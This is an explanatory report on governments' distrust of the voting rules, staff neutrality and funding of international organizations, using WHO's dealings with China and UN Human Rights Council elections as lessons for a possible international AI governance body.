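# Distrust of International Organizations' Neutrality, Staffing and Voting Rules in AI Governance

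## How international organizations vote, hire and raise money

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty to do what they cannot easily do alone. Governments have founded specialized ones to control the effects of new technologies since the nineteenth century, as Zamora noted in *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (1980). Researchers and diplomats have recently proposed international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) that would study its risks, write safety standards for it, or inspect the companies that build the most capable systems.

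A government can accept that someone should oversee AI systems and still refuse to give the job to an international body. One reason is fear of capture, meaning that a single state or bloc gains lasting control of the organization's decisions and turns it against the purpose its members agreed on. Another is distrust of the staff, who may keep serving their home governments. A third is that equal voting would give little weight to the countries with the most advanced AI industries. At the end of 2026, nearly all frontier AI labs, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example) or China (Moonshot and Alibaba). If every member of the United Nations had one vote in an AI body, those two countries would have two of the 193 votes.

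### Objections to bias and objections to any outside authority

All three objections already appear in AI diplomacy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, has a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. This is a complaint about capture, and it includes the charge, reported by The Diplomat (2025), that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

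In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). Ukraine abstained, and its delegate objected that the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank, according to the UN meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Panel members serve in a personal capacity and are not UN staff, but the worry that individuals may have divided loyalties is the same for both.

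UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the 40-member scientific panel on AI because it would let all states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A state with frontier labs may object to that equal footing.

The general defence of sovereignty is separate from distrust of how international organizations work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy chief, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports this alongside the American position that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. Even if an AI body had incorruptible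 officials, no dominant bloc and a voting rule that everyone thought fair, so that fears of capture, partisan staff and hostile majorities no longer applied, Kratsios's objection would remain, because it concerns who has the right to decide, however well they decide.

Governments tend to combine two complaints, that an international body is biased and that it has any authority over them at all. Some of their complaints are about neither. The Action Plan also attacks "burdensome regulations" and codes of conduct that do not fit American values, in passages quoted by Tech Policy Press in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*. These are objections to the rules themselves, and they would remain even if a neutral body had written the rules. A better voting rule or a stricter hiring code may reassure a government that fears bias, but it would not satisfy one that rejects all outside authority.

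### Assembly, board and secretariat

Most large international organizations have three bodies. Every member sits in the plenary assembly, which decides general policy and usually the budget. A smaller executive board meets more often and handles current business. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a secretary-general or director-general.

The assembly is formally supreme, but it may decide little. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, each member appoints one governor, and the governors have delegated most of their powers to an executive board. Gianaris (1990), in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank*, counted 22 executive directors for 154 member states. Six states with large financial quotas each appointed a director, and groups of other countries elected the remaining sixteen. The board made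 most of the decisions. Board membership can also favour states with technical capacity. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, states with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 board seats, and the general conference of all members elects the other 22.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes two ways in which states give up authority. States delegate when they hand tasks to international agents such as a secretariat, so distrust of staff is a worry about delegation. They pool authority when they accept collective decisions, which means choosing whether to keep or surrender the national veto. Fear of being outvoted is a worry about pooling. Capture can happen through either, since a state that cannot win a vote in the assembly may still place its own people in the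 offices that draft the proposals.

### Voting rules

Organizations differ most visibly in how they vote. The table lists the main voting rules with an example of each. The examples and most of the dates come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough.

| Rule | A proposal passes if | Example | When it spread |
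|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every member agrees | Council of the League of Nations, on most questions | The usual rule of early organizations |
| Simple majority | more than half of those voting are in favour | UN General Assembly, on ordinary questions | Technical unions in the nineteenth century; most UN agencies after 1945 |
| Qualified majority | support reaches a higher threshold, such as two-thirds | IAEA General Conference, on finances and amendments | UN agencies after 1945 |
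| Weighted voting | states holding enough of an unequal share-out of votes are in favour | IMF | Commodity organizations after the First World War; lending bodies from 1944 |
| Veto | the threshold is met and no veto-holder votes against | UN Security Council: nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | 1945, for the five permanent members |
| Consensus | no member formally objects, and nobody votes | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Organizations founded since 1990 |

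Unanimity is slow because any member can veto a decision. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) offers a simple explanation for why it survives. No outside power can make a sovereign state obey a collective decision, so the voting system has to give members their own reasons to comply, and in the paper's model unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. An AI body would have the same difficulty, since it could outvote the United States or China but could not force either to comply.

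International organizations first adopted majority voting in the technical unions, which had narrow powers and whose delegates were often specialists who minded less about losing a vote. The rule of one state, one vote gives each member the same vote whatever its population, wealth or technology, which fits the principle of sovereign equality in Article 2 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945). But according to Forethought, powerful states foresaw that the majority would often outvote them in the General Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not be binding. Sommerer and colleagues found that greater pooling, in which states give up the veto, goes with better decision-making performance.

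Weighted voting responds to the complaint that giving every state one vote ignores how much more some have at stake. At the IMF, each member's votes follow its quota, which reflects the size of its economy. Quota changes and amendments need 85 percent of the votes, and only the United States has a large enough share to block them alone. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a dispute that recurs across organizations, in which rich states ask for more power because they pay more and poor states invoke sovereign equality. In 1985 the US Congress wrote its side of that dispute into law with the Kassebaum Amendment, which limited US payments to a fifth of the UN's budget until votes on budget matters were proportional to contributions.

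Equal votes for states are not equal votes for people, either. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the Security Council veto on this ground. One vote per nation, he argued, would give a citizen of Iceland as much voting power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, retells the episode and points out the weakness in it: by the same reasoning India, Indonesia and Brazil should have had more voting rights than Britain or France. Anyone who wants to weight votes in an AI body will meet this reply. Population, money and computing power each produce a different ranking of states, and each state can be expected to prefer the measure on which it does well. (Forethought tentatively thinks weighted votes feasible among Western allies.)

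Consensus is less demanding than unanimity because a delegation need not support the text, only refrain from formally objecting to it. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016), a working draft that covers 219 organizations, found consensus to be the main rule in 27 percent of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60 percent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Practices vary widely, however. At the International Renewable Energy Agency, consensus is possible even when two members object. At the IMF, the chair sums up the sense of the meeting, which means a position supported by directors with enough votes to carry it, so voting weights still matter even without a formal vote.

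Formal voting rules therefore matter even in organizations that rarely vote. Payton reports that the General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, and argues that states bargain with a possible vote in mind. States that expect to lose a vote push for consensus, whether or not they are major powers. On that argument, states with frontier labs should want consensus in any AI body with a large membership. Consensus would protect them from being outvoted, but it would leave the public without a record of what each state wanted. Gould sees this secrecy as a main attraction of consensus for democratic governments.

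Past practice offers no obvious model for an AI body. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, compared 266 organizations and found that security bodies tend to use unanimity, bodies with many founding members tend to use majority voting, and bodies that cannot work without certain states tend to use weighted votes. A global AI regulator would fit all three descriptions. States whose membership is essential can also set conditions for joining. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of producers of aluminium ore, and the other founders accepted unanimity so that Australia would join. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, conclude that every major voting system is unsatisfactory in some way, because a rule that makes decisions easy also makes it easy to override a member's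 legitimate interests.

### Whom the staff serve

International civil servants have a duty of neutrality and may not take instructions from any government. Delegates who vote in an assembly do not have this duty, because their role is to represent their governments. Gianaris records that the IMF's founders likewise decided that directors on its board would answer to the countries they represent.

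The standard wording of that duty is in Article 100 of the UN Charter, part of *Chapter XV*. The Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as international officials. Member states undertake to respect the international character of the work and not to try to influence the staff. Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, became the best-known defender of this independence. The chapter contains no penalty for a government that pressures its nationals on the staff. It also makes the choice of Secretary-General political, because the General Assembly appoints on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

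Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, but it also requires recruiters to give "due regard" to finding staff on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The text clearly ranks merit first, but a government that counts its nationals in a secretariat can easily come to regard their posts as its own.

An AI body would find it unusually hard to hire for both expertise and regional balance. People who have trained or tested frontier models work mostly in a handful of companies in two countries, so a secretariat that hired on expertise alone might look like an extension of those companies or their governments. Hiring mainly by region would look fairer, but the staff might not understand what they were inspecting. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, asked for both merit-based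 selection and regional and academic diversity when the Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel. Secondment, in which a government lends an employee to an organization, usually with a post to return to, would fill expert jobs quickly, but the official's career would depend on the lender.

### Who pays

Assessed contributions are dues that members owe under a fixed scale. The United States owes 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, according to the Stimson Center's *How to Deal with Trump at UNGA 80*. Voluntary contributions are gifts that the donor may tie to a purpose.

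Tied gifts give donors influence because they bypass the vote. When an assembly adopts an assessed budget, the members decide together what the money is for. A donor who pays for one programme decides alone, and can do so again each time the grant comes up for renewal. If an AI agency drew a third of its income from dues and the rest from tied gifts, its assembly might rank ten tasks by importance, only for the staff to work on the four that had sponsors. This would not breach Article 100, because nobody needs to instruct an official. But managers who depend on the next grant may still hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the donor.

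Dues are a safer source of income, but not a fully reliable one. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. In February 2026 the United Nations noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that threshold. A large payer, by contrast, has leverage over the organization. The Stimson Center describes two American rescissions in August 2025, of $1 billion and $1.36 billion, from accounts that fund UN activities, and a budget request that would have emptied two accounts customarily used for assessed dues. The UN gets more than a fifth of its regular budget from the United States, so it has reason to listen to that member whatever the voting rule.

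### What an AI body might do

How much an international organization's voting, hiring and funding rules matter depends on its powers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight functions that such a body could perform. Four spread knowledge or technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four make and enforce rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance through audits and licences, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

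Bias in an international organization does more damage when the organization has more power. If a scientific panel slants its assessment of the evidence, governments can read the underlying studies and disregard the assessment. A slanted standard is harder to ignore, because national regulators and buyers may adopt it and shut out companies that built their systems differently. Inspectors would need to see how a lab trains and secures its models. Those details are commercial secrets and may be military ones, and a disloyal inspector could pass them to their home country. In a licensing body, a hostile majority could stop a lab from releasing a model.

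A state that distrusts the eventual regulator also has reason to contest the scientific panel, because licensing decisions would rest on a standard, and the standard on somebody's reading of the evidence. Ho and colleagues name politicization as a main challenge even for a body that only assesses evidence.

No global AI body has the power to issue licenses or compel compliance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that states have kept the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments, and that those commitments are non-binding "soft law". The strongest fears about neutrality therefore concern powers that governments have not yet granted, so evidence for those fears has to come from older organizations.

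## The World Health Organization and the charge of deference to China

Among older organizations, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency for health, is one of the most direct tests of the fear of capture. Its largest donor has left, citing political bias as one reason.

### The American charge

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO). His order, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), accused WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, of failing to reform, and of an "inability to demonstrate independence from the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". Trump did not name those states, but in May 2020 he had said that China had "total control" of the organization. On the day the United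 States left, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, that "nations hostile to American interests" had driven WHO's agenda. They also accused WHO of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved American lives.

In the order, Trump also objected to the size of American dues and wrote that China contributes "nearly 90 percent less", a comparison that mixes dues with voluntary contributions. American dues averaged about $111 million a year in recent years, and American voluntary contributions about $570 million, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. WHO bases its dues on the UN scale, under which China's share from 2022 to 2024 was about 15 percent and the American share 22 percent. On those shares,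 China's dues would have been roughly $77 million a year, about 30 percent below the American figure. The gap approaches 90 percent only if one includes voluntary contributions.

HHS dates the American exit to 22 January 2026, but WHO's other members do not accept that it is complete. WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving. The United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It still owes about $280 million for 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's plenary body, agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains, as Health Policy Watch reported in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. (The wider American review of memberships, which also took in UNESCO, came after the WHO order.)

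Argentina made a similar complaint. In February 2025 President Javier Milei's spokesman blamed WHO's guidelines for the largest shutdown in history and said that WHO had lost its independence because of some countries' political influence, according to AP's *Argentina says it will withdraw from the World Health Organization, echoing Trump* (2025). Argentina gave notice on 17 March 2025 and declared the process complete exactly a year later, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*. It had never reserved a right to leave, so its legal case is weaker than the American one. At the Assembly of May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognising the exit and a bloc led by Norway opposed it. Delegates agreed only to take note of Argentina's letter, Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From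 WHO*. WHO responded similarly when seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, classing them as inactive members and letting them return a few years later for a fraction of their unpaid dues.

### January 2020

WHO (2026) gave its own chronology of the pandemic's first weeks in its reply to the American exit. On 31 December 2019, after the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, WHO asked China for more information and activated its emergency system. By 11 January 2020, when China reported the first death, WHO had alerted governments and published guidance. On 30 January, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern, then the highest alarm in international health law. Countries outside China had by then reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths.

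The chronology omits the public statements that critics object to most. On 14 January WHO posted on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". The post attributed the claim to China, and a senior WHO scientist told reporters that day that limited transmission between people was possible. But the post reached far more people than the warning, and it relied on the claim of a government that had not yet shared its data. China confirmed human-to-human transmission six days later.

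WHO's emergency committee of outside experts met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and Tedros held off. On 28 January he met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Two days later he declared the emergency and, in the same speech, praised China for setting a new standard in outbreak response.

The most thorough outside review of that decision came from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up at the Assembly's request. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, co-chaired it. The panel concluded in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, so the declaration came about eight days late. The director-general makes the decision after consulting the committee and the affected state, so China had no legal veto. A divided committee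 might explain the delay, but a lack of authority on the director-general's part does not. The effect of the delay is also hard to judge. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments did little even after WHO had raised the alarm.

In June 2020 the Associated Press reported, based on recordings of internal WHO meetings, that senior officials had complained in early January that China was giving them too little data. WHO was publicly thanking China for its openness at the time, apparently because officials hoped that praise would draw out more information. This was a poor way to inform the public, but the private complaints are evidence that the officials were not content to believe Beijing and had not taken its side.

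### Taiwan

Taiwan is not a WHO member, and American officials treat its exclusion as proof of bias. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said that Taiwan had warned of the Wuhan pneumonia at the end of 2019 and that WHO had ignored it, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Taiwan's message of 31 December 2019 asked for information about atypical pneumonia cases in Wuhan and mentioned that the authorities had isolated patients. Taiwan's government argues that any health professional would have inferred contagion from the isolation, but WHO replied that the message did not mention human-to-human transmission. WHO had also learned of the cluster from other sources that day, so the charge that it ignored a unique warning is weak.

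Taiwan's exclusion is better evidence of political influence. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, under the name Chinese Taipei, while its government was on good terms with Beijing. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted, although nothing about Taiwan's hospitals or laboratories had changed. China has prevailed on this question for years, which has somewhat undermined the WHO's job of tracking disease everywhere.

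But the secretariat did not produce this result alone. Member states, most of which recognise Beijing as the government of China, have repeatedly declined to put Taiwan's participation on the Assembly's agenda. China's standing majority on an issue it cares about deeply shows that it has real influence over the WHO, but does not show that it controls how the WHO investigates an outbreak.

### The search for the origin of the virus

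China had more direct control over the investigation of how the pandemic began. WHO and China agreed the terms of a joint mission in July 2020, and Chinese experts worked alongside foreign ones when the mission went to Wuhan in early 2021. The team did not inspect the laboratories. Staff of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, verbally assured it that they followed proper safety procedures. In March 2021 the team judged that the virus had most likely passed from bats to people through another animal, and that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely.

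On the day the report was published, Tedros said the laboratory question needed further investigation, and he was among those who called on China to be more open, as CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reported in *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump*. He later set up a standing group of 27 outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), to continue the work.

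SAGO's final report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025), is a detailed record of what China withheld:

- 508 genetic sequences from patients infected in January and February 2020
- health records of laboratory staff in Wuhan
- biosafety documents and past audits of the laboratories
- interviews with staff at the Institute and at the city's disease-control centre

China refused the request for laboratory audits and interviews and proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead. Chinese researchers had also held genetic data from the Wuhan animal market since early 2020. SAGO learned of the data only in 2023, when foreign scientists who had analysed it disclosed it.

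The experts concluded that most of the published evidence supports an animal origin. They could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information they needed to assess one. In its press release, WHO (2025) repeated the complaint about missing data and quoted Tedros as saying that all hypotheses, "including zoonotic spillover and lab leak", had to remain under consideration.

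Like China, the United States withheld evidence. WHO asked for the data behind US government reports on the virus's origins, some of which favoured a laboratory accident, and did not get it. SAGO had no raw data from any source.

The author list also bears on the worry about divided loyalties. SAGO's members served in a personal capacity, yet those from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to name them as authors. A fourth expert made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban member remained an author but recorded disagreement with considering a laboratory accident at all. The report does not give these experts' reasons, which may have been scientific. If governments did pressure some of them, that did not stop the others from publishing.

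### Capture or weakness

WHO's politeness towards China could mean that China had captured the organization, or that WHO needed China's cooperation because it had little power of its own. WHO has no right to enter a country and cannot compel a government to hand over data. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, it can ask a state to verify a report and can share information with other states if that state will not cooperate, but it cannot impose a penalty. Officials who need visas and patient files therefore have reason to keep the goodwill of any host government.

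If WHO deferred to China because it was weak, its officials should have been frustrated in private, deferred to other host countries that controlled access, and become more critical once they had little access to lose. If China had captured it, WHO should have protected China even when it had nothing to gain, and its criticism should not have grown. Internal records could settle much of the argument. They would point to capture if they showed that officials softened drafts after China objected, even with no visit or data at stake, or that staff who criticised Beijing faced reprisals.

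On the public record, WHO's weakness explains its deference to China better than capture does. Its officials complained about China in private, and its criticism grew sharper between 2020 and 2025. A captured organization would be unlikely to publish SAGO's list of requests that China refused. The United States was also paying WHO several times as much as China was, so if donors could buy deference, it should have received more than China did.

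WHO's weakness does not excuse everything, however. Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticised China's lack of openness during the 2003 SARS outbreak, when WHO had fewer legal powers than in 2020, and Tedros could have done the same. The need for access to outbreaks also does not, alone, explain Taiwan's exclusion well, because WHO gained no data by it.

An AI body would face the same problem if it depended on labs and governments for access. If it tested unreleased models by invitation, an evaluator might describe a lab's refusal as a scheduling difficulty, because publicly calling the lab evasive could mean not seeing its next model. This could happen without any government bribing or instructing anyone. The body would defer to whoever controls access, currently the United States as much as China. Countries without frontier labs would have the strongest reason to distrust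 the body's reports.

The remedies for capture and weakness conflict. To address weakness, the Independent Panel proposed that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. An AI body could have similar rights to inspect labs and publish refusals. But if a rival state had captured the body, stronger powers would give that rival a way into other countries' labs. A government that suspects capture will therefore want to limit these powers. Legal rights of entry do not end the argument either, as the disputes over weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran show.

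### Sovereignty and the new pandemic rules

WHO's members tried to write stronger rules after COVID-19. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States took no part in the final negotiations.

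The agreement does little to correct WHO's weakness. Under its wording, WHO has no authority to dictate national laws or impose travel bans or vaccine mandates. Matthew Kavanagh, who directs a global health policy centre at Georgetown University, said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that rich countries had watered down some key elements until they were closer to suggestions than requirements.

Governments are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens, a dispute that has little to do with China's conduct in 2020. Under the annex, countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and data on them, and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Participating drug companies would give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their production during a pandemic. Poorer countries do not want to hand over samples and then be among the last to get the vaccine, as many were with COVID-19.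 The agreement cannot take effect without the annex, and in May 2026 members extended the talks, Reuters reported in *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026). They now have until the May 2027 Assembly, unless they call a special session sooner.

The United States has also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations that WHO members adopted in 2024, partly to create a higher level of alert for pandemics. Trump's order of January 2025 had already declared that the amendments would not bind the United States, and in July 2025 Rubio and Kennedy formally rejected them as a threat to American sovereignty. The regulations allow any state to reject amendments. WHO responds that governments have the final say, and that during the pandemic it recommended masks, vaccines and distancing, but never mask mandates, vaccine mandates or lockdowns.

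WHO is right on the legal point. A government may still feel pressure to follow advice it is free to ignore, because its own citizens and courts may treat the advice as the standard of good practice. That concern is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about China. If WHO had the power to enter the Wuhan laboratories in 2020 without China's consent, it could also enter American laboratories without American consent. Critics can avoid the contradiction only by asking WHO for more candour rather than more power, so that it would announce a government's refusal as soon as it happened.

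American opposition has continued since the exit. In October 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics that 153 countries supported, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026).

### Money after the American exit

WHO had begun to reform its funding before the United States left. For years dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors earmarked much of the rest. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the core budget by about 2030. They approved a 20 percent rise for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27. eNCA reported in *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* that the second rise should bring in an extra $90 million a year. That is less than a sixth of what the United States used to give voluntarily.

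WHO therefore cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and at the time of the decision it still had to find $1.7 billion of that. 林 recounts that, according to internal documents Reuters obtained, WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 of them within about six months.

The American exit has increased China's relative weight. Liu's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* reports that China is now the largest payer of dues, though its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025. In May 2025 a Chinese official promised WHO $500 million over five years. *China looks to grow its influence over WHO* (Axios, 2025) described the promise as an attempt to fill the vacuum. A spokesperson for China's diplomatic mission later said that the sum included mandatory dues, BusinessWorld reported. China's share of the dues is now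 about a fifth, or more than $100 million a year, so China could keep the promise by paying only its dues. Seventeen months after the promise, Newtalk found no record of a specific payment under it.

China has also put forward a public health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros. The Assembly is due to elect the next director-general in May 2027, the same month the suspension of the American vote would begin.

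## Electing rights-violating states to the UN Human Rights Council

Critics of the UN Human Rights Council object to its members, whereas WHO's critics mostly blame its officials and their dealings with one government. The Council's 47 member states meet in Geneva, review every country's human rights record and appoint investigators for the worst cases. Its elected members regularly include governments that jail their opponents, and these governments can then vote on proposals to investigate their own conduct. An AI body with an elected board could develop the same problem if states that evaded its safety rules won seats on the board overseeing those rules.

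### Why the UN abolished the earlier commission

Until 2006 the UN's main human rights body was the Commission on Human Rights, which had 53 member states. Libya chaired it in 2003. Sudan was re-elected to it in 2004, while Sudanese forces and allied militias were killing civilians in Darfur. Human Rights Watch (2005) complained that governments with extremely poor records often blocked any condemnation of themselves. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, wrote in *Excerpt from Kofi Annan's Report on UN Reform* that states had sought seats "not to strengthen human rights but to protect themselves against criticism". He proposed a smaller council whose members would each need two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly.

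The Assembly created the Council on 15 March 2006 and required a majority of all UN members, not two-thirds, to elect a state. The vote was 170 to 4, with the United States opposed. Its ambassador, John Bolton, wanted the two-thirds rule and a ban on states under UN sanctions for human rights abuses or terrorism, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *72nd plenary meeting* (2006). Bolton also objected that suspending a member would take a larger majority than electing one.

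Cuba's delegate, by contrast, warned that fewer states could suspend a member than had elected it, because suspension takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, and abstentions do not count. Cuba also blamed the United States and the European Union for discrediting the Commission, saying they had used it to condemn poor countries while escaping scrutiny themselves. The delegate asked whether the new Council would ever hold the United States to account for torture at Guantánamo.

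### How states win seats

The rules are in resolution 60/251, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006). In practice an election works like this:

1. Each of the UN's five regional groups has a fixed number of seats: 13 for Africa, 13 for Asia and the Pacific, eight for Latin America and the Caribbean, seven for Western Europe and others, and six for Eastern Europe. About a third of the seats come up each year.
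2. Any UN member may stand for a seat in its own group. Candidates usually publish pledges on human rights.
3. All 193 members of the General Assembly vote by secret ballot on every group's candidates.
4. A candidate needs an absolute majority of the Assembly, currently 97 votes. If more candidates pass that mark than there are seats, those with the most votes win.
5. Winners serve for three years. After two consecutive terms they must leave for a while.

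The resolution also says that voters "shall take into account" each candidate's contribution to human rights and that members "shall uphold the highest standards". But no one decides whether a candidate meets this requirement, and because the ballot is secret, no one can check whether voters considered those contributions. The only penalty is suspension, which the Assembly has used twice, against Libya in 2011 and Russia in 2022.

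A regional group can also remove the choice by presenting a closed slate, a list with only as many candidates as seats. Voters can still leave a name off their ballots, and a candidate with fewer than 97 votes would lose, but no candidate on a closed slate has yet lost this way. Western states use closed slates too. Regional groups favor them because they spare governments a costly campaign and a possible humiliation, and because small states get a turn.

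The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organization that supports human rights defenders, listed the years with contested elections in *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). By that list, only 22 of the 95 regional slates between 2008 and 2026 offered voters a choice.

Vote trading weakens the standard further. A government promises to support another's candidacy for the Council in return for support elsewhere in the UN, for reasons unrelated to human rights. Saudi diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2015 appeared to show Britain and Saudi Arabia arranging to back each other in the 2013 Council election, in which both won seats. Argentina had collected more than 170 pledges of support before it dropped its candidacy in 2025, according to *Human Rights Council Elections 2025* (Krueger, 2025). Mexico promised in 2006 not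 to exchange votes for Council seats, but the secret ballot makes it hard to verify whether a government has kept such a promise or honored a trade.

### Open and closed elections compared

On 13 October 2026 the Assembly filled 15 seats, and all five slates were uncontested for the second year running. Kuwait received 173 votes and Jordan 171, according to Kuwait News' *الجمعية العامة للأمم المتحدة تنتخب 15 دولة لعضوية مجلس حقوق الإنسان* (2026). Ukraine received 162, according to KP.UA's *Україну обрали до Ради ООН з прав людини на період 2027-2029 років*. Burundi won another term. Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch criticizing Burundi's "abusive human rights conditions" and the UN spokesman replying that the lack of competition was a matter for member states.

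The table compares nine candidacies by governments with poor records.

| Year | Candidate | Votes | Slate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Venezuela | 105 | Open | Elected |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 90 | Open | Defeated |
| 2021 | United Arab Emirates | 180 | Closed | Elected |
| 2022 | Venezuela | 88 | Open | Defeated |
| 2023 | Russia | 83 | Open | Defeated |
| 2023 | China | 154 | Closed | Elected |
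| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 117 | Open | Defeated |
| 2025 | Vietnam | 180 | Closed | Elected |
| 2026 | Kuwait | 173 | Closed | Elected |

Saudi Arabia's second defeat, in 2024, best shows the effect of a closed slate. It received 117 votes, 20 more than an absolute majority. It lost only because six countries were competing for five Asian seats and the Marshall Islands, the winner with the fewest votes, received 124, according to figures from the advocacy group Human Rights Voices. If the Marshall Islands had not run, there would have been five candidates for five seats, and Saudi Arabia would have won with the same 117 votes.

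However, competition does not always keep abusive governments out. Freedom House (2019) reported that Costa Rica entered the 2019 race two weeks before the vote in order to keep Venezuela out, but lost by 105 votes to 96. China won on an open slate in 2020 with 139 votes. Magnier, in *China elected to UN Human Rights Council as Russia's bid is rejected*, mentions speculation that China would have lost in 2023 if its slate had been open, but the 2020 result makes that doubtful.

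Russia is the only country to have been suspended from the Council and then failed to win back its seat. The Assembly suspended it on 7 April 2022, six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The 93 votes were 79 percent of those cast but, as Cuba had warned, fewer than the 158 that had elected Russia in 2020. Russia gave up the seat in protest. In October 2023 it ran against Albania and Bulgaria for two seats and lost with 83 votes. That was far more than the 24 states that had openly opposed its suspension and close to the 82 that had either opposed it or abstained, so the secret ballot may have helped Russia as much as its opponents.

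### How many members are "not free"

The most commonly used measure comes from Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). The American non-profit scores each country on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, then rates it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. (American government grants long paid for much of its work, which governments with low ratings hold against it.)

UN Watch, an advocacy group that persistently criticizes the Council, counted 16 Not Free states among the Commission's 53 members in 2006, the Commission's last year, or 30 percent. The Council's membership was better at first but did not stay that way. After the 2018 election, 14 of its 46 members were Not Free, again 30 percent and the highest share since the Council's creation, according to a Freedom House analysis that Human Rights Voices reproduced.

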